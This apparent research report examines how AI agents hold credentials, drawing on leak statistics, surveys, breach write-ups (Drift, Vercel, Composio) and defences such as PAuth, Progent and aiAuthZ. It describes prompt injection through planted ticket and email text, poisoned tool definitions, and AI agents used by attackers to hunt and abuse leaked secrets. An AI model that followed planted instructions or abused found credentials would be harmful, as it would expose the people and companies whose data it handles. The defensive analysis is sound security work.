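The harm a thief could do with the 2,117 working secrets varies widely. Google API keys were the most common type, at 19.2%. Keys for three web-search and data-collection services (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave) made up another 34.1%, and a thief could mostly use these to run up charges on the owner's account. But about 300 (14%) were PostgreSQL database connection strings, which usually contain a user name and password and may let the holder change or delete data.

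GitGuardian partly blames official setup instructions for leaked keys. Setup guides for popular tool servers show the API key typed into the command that starts the server, or stored in a settings file that a developer later publishes with the code. A developer who follows these guides may well make the key public.

Coding agents also leak secrets. Over 2025, code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code contained secrets at about twice the general rate. The rate fell from 31 secrets per 1,000 changes in August to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. GitGuardian links the drop to the release of a better model in late September or to changes in how people used it.

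Owners often leave leaked secrets active for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Nearly 70% had worked a year earlier, so owners had cancelled only about 6% of the 2022 secrets in that year. Of the secrets from 2025, 77% still worked.

These secrets include all kinds of credentials, and those from 2022 predate MCP. Some presumably belong to abandoned projects, where a working key may not give access to anything valuable. GitGuardian says old keys remain valid because they are hard to rotate, since developers copy them into build systems, stored images and other repositories.

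GitGuardian measured how secrets were copied on 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected secrets. About 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and each working secret was in roughly eight places on the same machine. Of the machines, 59% were automated build machines rather than personal laptops. The sample includes only infected machines, so other machines may hold fewer secrets.

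### Surveys of shared accounts and keys

None of these scans can show that two agents share a credential, because the agents' requests look the same from outside. Researchers have asked companies instead, and four surveys from 2026 give a figure for credential sharing.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Agents typically act through a shared or generic service account | 43% |
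| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | More than 285 IT and security professionals | Agents use shared service accounts, or will | 35% |
| Gravitee | 919 executives and practitioners | Teams use shared API keys for agents | 45.6% |
| VentureBeat | 107 enterprises | Some agents share credentials | 69% |

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the fullest account of its survey question, which asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Respondents could choose several answers: 52% chose an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% the identity of a human user, while 12% were unsure. The shares add up to 174%, so many companies evidently use more than one kind of identity. The 43% is the proportion of respondents who have shared or generic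 accounts for some agents, not the proportion of agents that use them, and a "generic" account may have only one user.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) and helped write the survey questions. The title overstates the result, because 32% of respondents could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly" and the title counts everyone else as unable to do so clearly. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it.

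In its survey for Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 44% of respondents "use or plan to use" static API keys for their agents. Strata left out the plans when it repeated the result, and wrote that 44% use such keys. It gave the 35% figure for shared service accounts in the same sentence, so that figure presumably includes plans as well. Strata sells identity software, and Strata (2026) describes static credentials and shared accounts as pathways that agents can exploit.

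Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents, reports that 45.6% of teams use shared API keys for "agent authentication", in Claw Times' wording. This could mean that several agents share a key or that agents share one with people or other programs. Otsuka and colleagues cite the figure second-hand, and OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives the sample size as 919.

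The highest figure comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site rather than a security vendor. The sample was 107 enterprises, according to AInauten's *The agent security gap*. At least some agents shared credentials in 69% of them, and 32% gave every agent its own identity, according to *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026). A company with forty agents counts towards the 69% even if only two of them share a key. This condition is much easier to meet than generally relying on shared accounts, which may explain most of the difference from the other surveys. VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, which seems to be a later report, puts credential sharing at nearly two-thirds of companies' agent fleets.

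Probably somewhere between a third and two-thirds of companies that run agents let some of them share an account or key. The range is wide because surveys ask different questions, and none of the samples is known to be random. People who answer a survey on agent security may well be more interested in the subject than their peers at other companies. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey published in November 2026, in which four in ten companies had not yet worked out how their agents log in.

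### Internal servers and the permissions behind a key

Zhou and colleagues note that the search engines they used may miss servers behind firewalls, on private networks or behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many websites. Padilla adds that most servers may run on users' own machines, which outside scans cannot reach. Both studies would probably miss the eight tool servers of the company with five agents.

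Internal systems may well be worse. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones, and 28% of the incidents it recorded arose entirely outside code, in chat, ticket and documentation tools. The internal repositories belong to organizations that use its products, so they are not a representative sample of all companies. But GitGuardian suggests the reason is that developers take less care where they don't expect strangers, which would apply equally to tool servers. The owners of the open server with 5,000 customer records, for example, thought it was internal.

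Counts of working secrets do not measure how much access each secret gives. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets have little impact because they belong to test systems or to accounts with few permissions. But it also found that a single token for the note-taking service Notion, left in a public workspace of the agent OpenClaw, exposed all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

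The evidence on permissions again comes from what people say about their own companies. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their own agents did not have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. The 74% and 94% figures can both be true if most people think excessive access is a problem at other companies. Cequence Security sells protection for agents and the interfaces they call, so a gap between confidence and practice is good for its business.

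According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), the password company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Among the developers, 40% gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or settings files. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. The outage took a long time to trace because the administrator's company kept almost no records for non-human accounts.

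### Whether harm followed

A scan can find an unprotected server, but it can't show whether an attacker has already been there. Padilla and Zhou et al. confirmed weaknesses without exploiting them for data, and GitGuardian checks whether a key works, not who else has used it.

Survey figures for harm depend heavily on what counts as an incident. OODA Loop reports that 88% of respondents to Gravitee's survey had had security incidents involving agents within a year. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) puts agent-related incidents at 65%, based on a survey of 418 professionals commissioned by Token Security, a vendor. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 61% of the affected organizations had suffered data exposure. Cequence Security also reports 65%, but for agents that acted outside their intended scope, and 29% when near-misses are excluded.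 In the 1Password survey, 33% of developers who use agents said that their company had had a breach or incident tied to non-human accounts with too many permissions.

Only that last question connects the harm to credentials, and it does not cover whether agents shared them. In VentureBeat's survey, *The agent security gap*, 47 of 74 companies with some credential sharing (63.5%) reported an incident or a near-miss in the past year, compared with 9 of 22 companies (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity.

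The difference of about 23 points is in the direction expected from the argument against sharing. But with so few companies, a conventional 95% interval runs from about −1 to 46 points, which just includes zero. VentureBeat calls the result an association, not proof of cause. The 22 companies are also fewer than the roughly 34 (32% of the sample) said to give every agent its own identity, and the published summaries don't explain why.

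Company size could account for some of the gap. The rate of incidents and near-misses was 63% at companies with at least 1,000 employees, against 54% for the whole sample. A company that runs a hundred agents has more chances to share a key than one that runs three, and more chances for something to go wrong, whether or not the shared key is the cause.

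## Breaches that spread through stolen tokens

Some companies have published how an intruder got from one system to the next in their own breaches, which a survey that counts incidents does not show. They did so mainly because their customers had to replace credentials quickly and needed to know which ones. In the three fullest accounts, the intruder took tokens or keys that customers had stored with a company whose product connects to other systems.

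### A chatbot's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. A company can connect it to Salesforce, a service for keeping customer records, and to email and other systems. Each connection needs a credential, so Drift's maker, Salesloft, held tokens for every system that companies had connected. In August 2025, an intruder used these tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts.

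The break-in had begun months earlier, on 22 March 2025, according to Salesloft's updates on the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder also used Salesloft's personal access tokens to look for stored secrets, then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

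Salesloft has not published how the intruder got into GitHub, as the security news site CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025. The closing summary of the investigation by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired, mentions the personal access tokens but not how the intruder obtained them. The step from GitHub to AWS is also unexplained. The intruder may have opened the cloud account with a secret taken from environment variables or with one of the secrets that Salesloft later found in its code and replaced, but the company has not confirmed this.

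*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, concluded that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. Customer records are a good place to find them because people sometimes paste credentials into support requests.

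On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the access and refresh tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. But the intruder had also taken tokens for other services. On 9 August, the intruder had used tokens for a feature called Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic had received no notice that the breach affected it, but checked anyway. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

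Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to revoke the key at that service themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's separate sales product as a precaution, which stopped that product's customers from synchronizing their records, although Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there.

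BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* (2025) gives the most often repeated count of organizations affected by the breach. Salesloft's updates give no total, and Cloudflare (2025), itself a victim, mentions only hundreds of organizations.

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, used Drift on its own site. In its account of the intrusion, Cloudflare gives the times of the intruder's requests to the second.

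| August 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The intruder tests an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, and it is invalid |
| 12 | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen Drift credential and lists the types of record there |
| 13–14 | The intruder studies and samples the support cases, counts accounts and users, and looks up the limits on requests |
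| 16 | The intruder returns after nearly 48 hours and counts the support cases |
| 17 | The intruder copies the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deletes the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and extends its investigation |

Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs. Some customers had put secrets into support requests, although Cloudflare had not asked them to. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity connected to them, although the intruder had held them for more than a week by then.

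That text may have contained more credentials than the 104 tokens Cloudflare found. Cloudflare searched for its own secrets, but customers might also have pasted in database passwords or other companies' keys, which Cloudflare could neither recognize reliably nor cancel. It therefore told customers to treat anything they had shared through support as compromised. The token that the intruder tested on 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, may have come from another Drift customer in the same way, but Cloudflare could not determine its source.

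In this way, a credential stolen from a chatbot company exposed credentials for the accounts of Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift. The intruder did not have to manipulate the chatbot. Each company had its own token, but this did not help once the intruder reached the place where Salesloft kept them all.

The Drift account at Cloudflare could read support cases and query the list of users, though a chatbot that passes on visitors' messages presumably needs to create records far more than it needs to read old ones. Cloudflare advises other companies to give outside applications only the access they need and to restrict the network addresses from which they can connect. Salesloft published a list of the addresses Drift used, and the intruder connected to Cloudflare's data from addresses not on it. Okta, which also used Drift, blocked an attempt to use its stolen token.

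The intruder worked through Drift's own account, so the account name in the logs did not distinguish theft from normal use. Salesloft and Google gave customers two other things to look for: network addresses and the names that programs send with their requests. These identify an intruder only if the intruder doesn't imitate the genuine program or work from its machines.

### One employee's AI tool

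Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its customers store their programs' environment variables there, often including keys to databases and outside services. In April 2026, Vercel announced that an intruder had read some of these variables.

According to Vercel (2026), the intrusion began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one of Vercel's employees used. Somebody had compromised the OAuth application that connected the tool to Google Workspace, potentially affecting hundreds of users at many organizations. The intruder used this access to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel, and then used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder moved into one of Vercel's own environments, listed customers' variables and decrypted some of them.

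One employee's choice of tool thus exposed the secrets of companies that had no dealings with Context.ai. Vercel has not disclosed which permissions the employee granted, how an outside application's permissions let someone take over the whole account, or how the intruder got from that account into an internal environment. This last step matters most to Vercel's customers, because an ordinary account should not be able to decrypt their data.

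When a customer marks a variable as sensitive, nobody can read its value back through Vercel afterwards, although the customer's program still receives it. Variables that the customer hasn't marked can be decrypted to readable text. Vercel calls these non-sensitive, even though it warns customers that they may contain API keys, database credentials and signing keys.

The intruder read non-sensitive variables. Vercel's bulletin originally said there was no evidence of access to sensitive ones, but the final version, which closed the incident on 16 October, omits that statement without explanation. It reports no loss of sensitive values and still advises replacing the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

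Breach reports rarely allow a comparison like this, in which one intruder in one system encountered both protected and unprotected secrets. Customers chose which variables to mark as sensitive, so the marked ones probably belonged to more careful companies. That hardly weakens the comparison, because the protection depends on how Vercel stores a value, not on who owns it. A bigger problem is that the intruder may not have tried very hard to get the marked variables, perhaps because the unmarked ones were enough. A program that receives a sensitive variable can print it, so someone able to deploy altered code might have obtained the value that way. Vercel told customers to look for unexpected deployments, which suggests that it took this possibility seriously.

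Vercel first contacted a limited group of customers and recommended that they replace their credentials immediately. It then searched its logs for requests that read variables and found a few more affected accounts. It also found a few customer accounts that had apparently been compromised by other means, unrelated to Vercel. Vercel has not published the number of customers or variables involved, and nothing public shows what the intruder did with the values.

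Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project, or even the whole account, would not make them safe. The keys in a project's variables give access to other services, and a copied database password works until somebody changes it at the database.

### A platform that stored tokens for agents

Composio sells ready-made connections between AI agents and other services. A developer's agent calls Composio with a Composio API key, and Composio uses a stored credential to act on the user's account at GitHub, Gmail or another service. On 21 May 2026, an intruder got into this gateway.

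Composio (2026) describes the intrusion as a series of steps, each of which gave the intruder more power than the last:

1. The intruder tried many combinations of exploits against Composio's systems, using attack patterns that Composio thinks a language model had generated. One of them gave access to an internal agentic tool that monitored the infrastructure and reported failing connectors.
2. The intruder abused that tool to gain elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors.
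3. From there, the intruder registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs tools.
4. After further escalation, the intruder could run any code in the sandbox.

A monitoring tool needs to see failures, but it has no obvious need for control over the repair systems. Composio may have connected the two so that detected faults would be repaired automatically, which is a reasonable goal. The repair systems then seem to have trusted the monitoring tool, and the sandbox seems to have accepted definitions from the repair systems, which would make them a chain of confused deputies. Composio has not published the permissions involved, so the exact fault at each step is still a guess.

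A model can refuse to follow a poisoned tool description. But in Composio's account, the malicious definitions were a step towards running code on the machine, and their success does not seem to have depended on a model's judgement.

Composio also reported that the intruder had compromised some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to enter auxiliary systems through magic links, which are emailed links that log in whoever opens them. Anyone with a token that gives access to a person's mail can therefore log in as that person to any system that accepts such links. Composio says this happened in its staging system, where it tests software before release, and advises other companies to turn off magic links for such systems. It does not explain how this route fits with the four steps.

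The intruder took 5,001 GitHub connections. The bulletin also lists the loss of 12 Gmail connections and 29 connections to about two dozen other services. Of these 41, 19 were Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies roughly 1.7 million active connections. It does not explain why 99% of the stolen connections were to GitHub. The intruder may have wanted code and the secrets in it, or may have reached only some of the stored connections.

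One of the stolen GitHub tokens belonged to Composio itself and gave access to its production code. To stop the intruder from studying the code for new flaws, Composio obfuscated it, starting with the login systems, and took its dashboard offline during the work.

The intruder probably reached a cache that also held 5,241 of the API keys that customers' software uses to call Composio. Composio could not determine whether anyone had copied them. Someone with a single key could act for all the users a developer had connected. Developers could also have Composio return a user's actual access token, an option Composio removed after the breach.

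Composio then revoked credentials in several rounds:

- It revoked the connections it knew the intruder had taken, and all users' GitHub tokens as a precaution.
- It revoked the 5,241 cached keys, and acknowledged that this might have caused downtime for customers.
- It deleted every API key created before 11 p.m. Pacific time on 22 May. The deletion started 24 hours after that cut-off and 18 hours after Composio's first advisory about leaked keys, and any customer who had not switched to a new key lost service.
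- It revoked user tokens at about 100 connected services, so users had to approve their connections again.

Composio also restricted existing API keys to the network addresses each customer had called from in the two weeks before the incident. Requests with a valid key then failed if the customer was using a VPN or its address had changed. For a company whose agents depend on the platform, the response may have been more disruptive than the theft. Composio could not easily have avoided the disruption, because it did not know which keys the intruder had, and replacing keys more slowly would have left any stolen ones working.

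Composio could not revoke some tokens, which it says account for under 5% of connections. It gives the example of Google, which refuses to revoke the token of an application that a company's administrator has approved, even though the token still works. If that share applies to all active connections, it could mean tens of thousands of them. Composio also cannot cancel the keys for most connections that use an API key, because only the user can do that at the service that issued the key. It asked developers to tell their users this and contacted more than 50 service providers so that the providers could cancel keys themselves.

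Composio warned that deleting a connection on its platform did not guarantee that the token stopped working at the provider, for the same reason that deleting a Vercel project did not protect its keys. A user who deleted the connection could easily have believed that the token no longer worked.

The investigation was still open as of the last update, dated 27 May. Composio had not identified the flaw that let the intruder in, or explained how running code in the sandbox gave access to the GitHub tokens. It declined to say whether the intruder had read users' emails, messages or projects. It told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May.

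### From days to minutes

Composio and Vercel both remarked on how fast the intruder moved. Two other cases have recorded times for the whole attack, from one stolen credential to control of a cloud account or a store of keys.

The Hacker News (2026) relays Google's account of a group that Google calls UNC6426. In August 2025, attackers added credential-stealing code to nx, a software package for programmers. When an employee of the victim company opened a code editor with an nx plugin, the plugin updated itself and the malicious code ran. The code was designed to search for secrets using an AI tool already installed on the machine. Socket, a security company, observed that a program that can start such a tool gains all of the tool's access.

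Two days after attackers obtained an employee's GitHub token, UNC6426 used it to explore the company's GitHub environment and extract secrets from its automated build system, including the credentials of a GitHub service account. The company had configured AWS to trust identities issued by GitHub so that its workflows could deploy software without a stored AWS key. UNC6426 used the service account to request temporary AWS tokens for the deployment role. That role could create other roles, and UNC6426 used it to create one with full administrator permissions.

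The attackers went from a stolen token to administrator access in less than 72 hours. If that includes the two days of waiting, the active part took a day at most. They then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, decrypted application keys, and made all the company's internal repositories public.

The AWS tokens were short-lived, but UNC6426 could request new ones for as long as it controlled the service account. AWS accepted the requests because they carried a genuine identity from an issuer that the company had configured it to trust. Google blamed the deployment role, which it called overly permissive.

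Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that Microsoft observed attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), the operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August.

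In one case, an agent found an application's client secret in public code on GitHub and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as that application. Five minutes after the search started, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys and passwords. According to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian, a batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface, and the agent succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

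The article concludes that the agent needed no human help. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) is more cautious, and reports that Microsoft treats such corrections as signs of how the agents behave. It also notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that a Microsoft report of 25 November links the case to agentic software in general, but not to ARTEX by name.

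The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, so they don't measure how long the secret had been public. It could have been public for a day or, since owners often leave leaked secrets active, for years. This case therefore can't support GitGuardian's argument, in the sponsored article, that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. It does show that an owner may have almost no time to react once an attacker starts looking.

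GitGuardian also tested the search separately, hiding nine credentials in a simulated repository and using a version of ARTEX that had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that a developer had apparently deleted. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when the instructions never mentioned credentials. The model then refused to use the credentials. Evidently an agent can search for credentials without much guidance, but whether it then logs in depends on the model and how the attacker has set it up.

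In October 2026, attackers made a similar attempt on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 obtained credentials for ConnectWise cloud applications that customers had connected to their Microsoft 365 accounts. The group tried the credentials on the accounts of more than 2,250 companies. At one point it made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four application credentials.

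The same group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 user accounts at eight organizations, and every attempt failed. The application credentials worked without any user signing in. At one company, an application gave itself the highest administrator role and added new secrets that would expire in 2028, so cancelling the original credential would not have ended the access. Nobody has published how the group obtained the ConnectWise credentials.

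Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* summarizes a case in which an attacker used two service accounts, which Microsoft calls service principals, in one company's Azure cloud. The attacker used one mainly to explore, completing more than 300 operations over 15.5 hours. With the other, the attacker attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes and deleted most, but not all, of the targeted storage accounts.

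Resource locks and deletion protection blocked some deletions that the account's roles would have permitted, and the locks would presumably still have worked against a more adaptable attacker. The company's SQL databases survived by luck, because the attacker's requests used an unsupported version of the interface. The agent in Microsoft's earlier case corrected the same kind of mistake in 28 seconds.

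Defenders moved much more slowly than the intruders. At Cloudflare, the main copy of data took less than four minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after that. Composio reacted on the day of the intrusion but took two more days to delete all the older API keys. Faster revocation would have limited later use of the tokens in both cases, but it could not have recovered data already stolen.

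### What case reports can establish

These reports show that such chains occur outside laboratories. The Drift breach has the best support because several organizations described it. Cloudflare's dates fall within the period that Google gives for the thefts, and two of the intruder's network addresses appear in the lists from Cloudflare, Google and Salesloft. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because Google owns Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft. The public depends on Vercel's and Composio's own bulletins for what happened inside those companies.

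Vercel called its attacker highly sophisticated, and Composio thought advanced AI had probably helped its attacker. Both companies judged mainly by the attacker's speed and knowledge of their systems, and neither published the evidence that would let outsiders check. They may be right, but companies have an interest in describing an attacker as exceptional because it makes them look less careless.

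The least documented part of these breaches is how the intruders first got in. Salesloft has not explained how its GitHub account was breached, Vercel did not explain in its bulletin how Context.ai lost control of its application, and Composio has not identified the flaw in its monitoring tool. As a result, outsiders know more about which permissions let the intruders continue than about which defences would have kept them out.

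Collections of such cases don't show how often stolen tokens lead to breaches. A breach becomes public only if the company notices it and then chooses or is required to report it. Companies that lost a token without consequences have little to report, and the five-minute case attracted attention because it was fast. Composio's 0.3% is the share of connections lost in one breach, not the chance that a similar platform will have one.

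A few reports include failed attempts, which makes it possible to calculate a success rate. According to the first Help Net Security article, the security company CrowdStrike found that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, and confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or under 5%. In the ConnectWise attack, Tom's Hardware reports, the security company Huntress saw attempts at almost 1,000 companies' accounts, more than 300 of them successful, or around 30%. The ConnectWise attacker already held working credentials, but the two rates also measure different things, since Huntress counted successful sign-ins and CrowdStrike counted activity after a break-in, which is harder to achieve. Neither rate applies to companies in general, because the attackers chose their targets.

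Judging what a particular control would have prevented is even harder, because a report describes the path one intruder took, and an intruder who finds that path blocked may take another. The protected variables at Vercel and the locks in the Azure case come closest to a test, because in each case a real attacker encountered protected items alongside similar unprotected ones. In the other cases, the argument has to rest on how the systems work. If the deployment role at UNC6426's victim had been unable to create other roles, the attackers could not have used it to create an administrator. But they would still have had the GitHub service account and the secrets in the build system, and the report doesn't show how much further access those would have given them.

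## Tests of least privilege for agents

Breach reports rarely show how much a narrower permission would have helped. Researchers can test the effect of a restriction by giving an agent the same tasks and attacks with and without it.

A company can narrow an agent's permissions in three ways. It can limit the scopes in the agent's token, so that a support agent can read tickets but not delete them. It can limit permission to a single task, such as answering ticket 812. It can check each tool call, including the parameters, before the call goes out. The company can also keep the credential where the model never sees it, which prevents the model from leaking it but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

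### Scopes that accumulate

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool server that rejects a call should list the scopes the call needs, returning error 401 if the call had no token and error 403 if the token lacked a permission. The agent must treat that list as authoritative for the operation. The protocol advises servers to list every scope an operation needs at once, because listing them one at a time would make the user go through several approval screens.

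The agent then adds the new scopes to its old ones, because the server's list may omit the old ones and a token with only the missing scope would fail at the next ordinary call. The table shows a week of the support agent's use of the ticket server, with invented scope names.

| Day | The employee's request | Scope the server names | Scopes in the agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | List a customer's open tickets | tickets:read | read |
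| Tuesday | Reply to one of them | tickets:write | read, write |
| Wednesday | Remove a duplicate | tickets:delete | read, write, delete |
| Thursday | Export last year's tickets for an audit | tickets:export | read, write, delete, export |
| Friday | List a customer's open tickets | None | read, write, delete, export |

On Friday the agent needs one scope but holds four. An instruction planted in a ticket that day could make it delete or export tickets, which the token would not have permitted on Monday. The procedure adds scopes but never removes them. Short-lived tokens don't solve this, because refreshing a token normally returns the same scopes. The company could discard the token after each task and start again with read access only, but the employee would then have to approve write access every day.

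An agent on a service account has no user to approve the additions. The specification lets it try the same procedure or give up. If it tries, the only limit is the account's own permissions, and the company's shared account has all twelve.

### Permission for one task

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes cannot solve the problem. A bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need a vast number of scopes to cover every amount and recipient. Some values are also unknown in advance. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card bill, the amount depends on the balance another bank's server reports.

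Their system, PAuth, treats the text of the task as the authorization:

1. The user signs the task, and a proxy sends the text to every connected tool server.
2. Each server has a language model translate the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program.
3. Ordinary code, without a model, works out from the program which call the server should expect, such as a transfer of the balance divided by four.
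4. When a server returns a value, it signs the value together with a record of how it was computed. The proxy attaches these signed values to later calls.
5. Each server compares the calls it receives with the one it expects, and asks the user about any that differ.

If the first bank reports a balance of $400, the second bank accepts a payment of $100 but questions one of $101. This limit holds even if malware has taken over the agent, because the agent cannot forge the first bank's signature.

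Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 improper calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. With the tasks in their original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 lacked a detail, such as the name of a new colleague that the agent was supposed to find in a message. Once the researchers added the missing details, all 100 ran without interruption. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server has to pay for its own translation.

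The 71% figure reflects how people write requests better than the 100% figure does, though it may be too low because AgentDojo deliberately includes such gaps to give attackers somewhere to hide instructions. PAuth also cannot predict text that a model writes. It treats that text as unknown and asks the user, so the support agent would need approval for every reply it wrote.

The design assumes that users read each task carefully before they sign it. An agent can avoid an interruption by looking up a missing detail, such as an address, highlighting it in the task and asking the user to sign the new text. If an attacker had altered the file containing the address, the attack would succeed unless the user noticed the error.

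### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against rules about tools and their parameters, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email says, and the rules at first allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs more tools.

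A language model proposes each change to the agent's permission rules. A logic solver, a program that gives the same answer every time, then checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. If they do, somebody has to approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. For example, an email might contain a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. That instruction may fool the model, but it cannot add permission to send email without an approval.

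Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The GPT-4o agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the researchers automatically accepted every proposal to widen the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates did not depend on a user reviewing the proposals carefully.

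On AgentDojo, freezing the rules at the start of the task made the agent complete fewer tasks and fall for more attacks than letting the rules change, presumably because frozen rules never tighten as the agent learns more. Refusing every change that widened the agent's permissions gave slightly better security than accepting them all. Only 6% of changes did so, so a person would have had few to review. With a person reviewing them, the attack rate fell to 0%, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments or approve a malicious address.

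*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent covers only tool calls, that its guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that planted text might loosen those rules. Shi and colleagues tested the last point by planting text that told the rule-writing model to allow the attacker's tools. Attacks became only marginally more successful, even with automatic approval. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

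Progent also prevented more than 95% of the previously successful attacks on a group of seven cooperating agents. All seven served the same user, so the researchers gave them one shared set of rules. The company with five agents would need a separate set for each agent. Progent supports this, but the test did not cover it.

### A check on another machine

If the rules run on the same machine as the agent, an attacker who gains control of that machine may be able to change them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the check to a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Each message from a person is signed with that person's secret key, and the gateway attributes every tool call to the sender of the latest verified message, so a ticket claiming that the owner has approved something has no effect. The gateway then checks the sender's role, the call's parameters and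 the number of recent calls.

Kodathala ran eight attacks on 15 models, five times each, and counted an attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in any of the five runs. Claude Fable 5 attempted none, Claude Opus 4.8 four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro five. With the gateway, no dangerous call reached a tool, and each of the gateway's decisions took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The calls were certain to be blocked because the rules barred the attacker's role from the tools that the attacks needed. The benefit, as Kodathala points out, is that the result no longer depends on the model.

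In a comparison of designs on nine reconstructed incidents, the full gateway stopped all nine, while a version that checked parameters but not who was asking stopped four. In the other five, the attacker wanted a tool that the owner legitimately used, so the reduced version had to either allow it for both or block it for both. A shared service account creates the same difficulty, since the service behind it cannot distinguish one agent's calls from another's.

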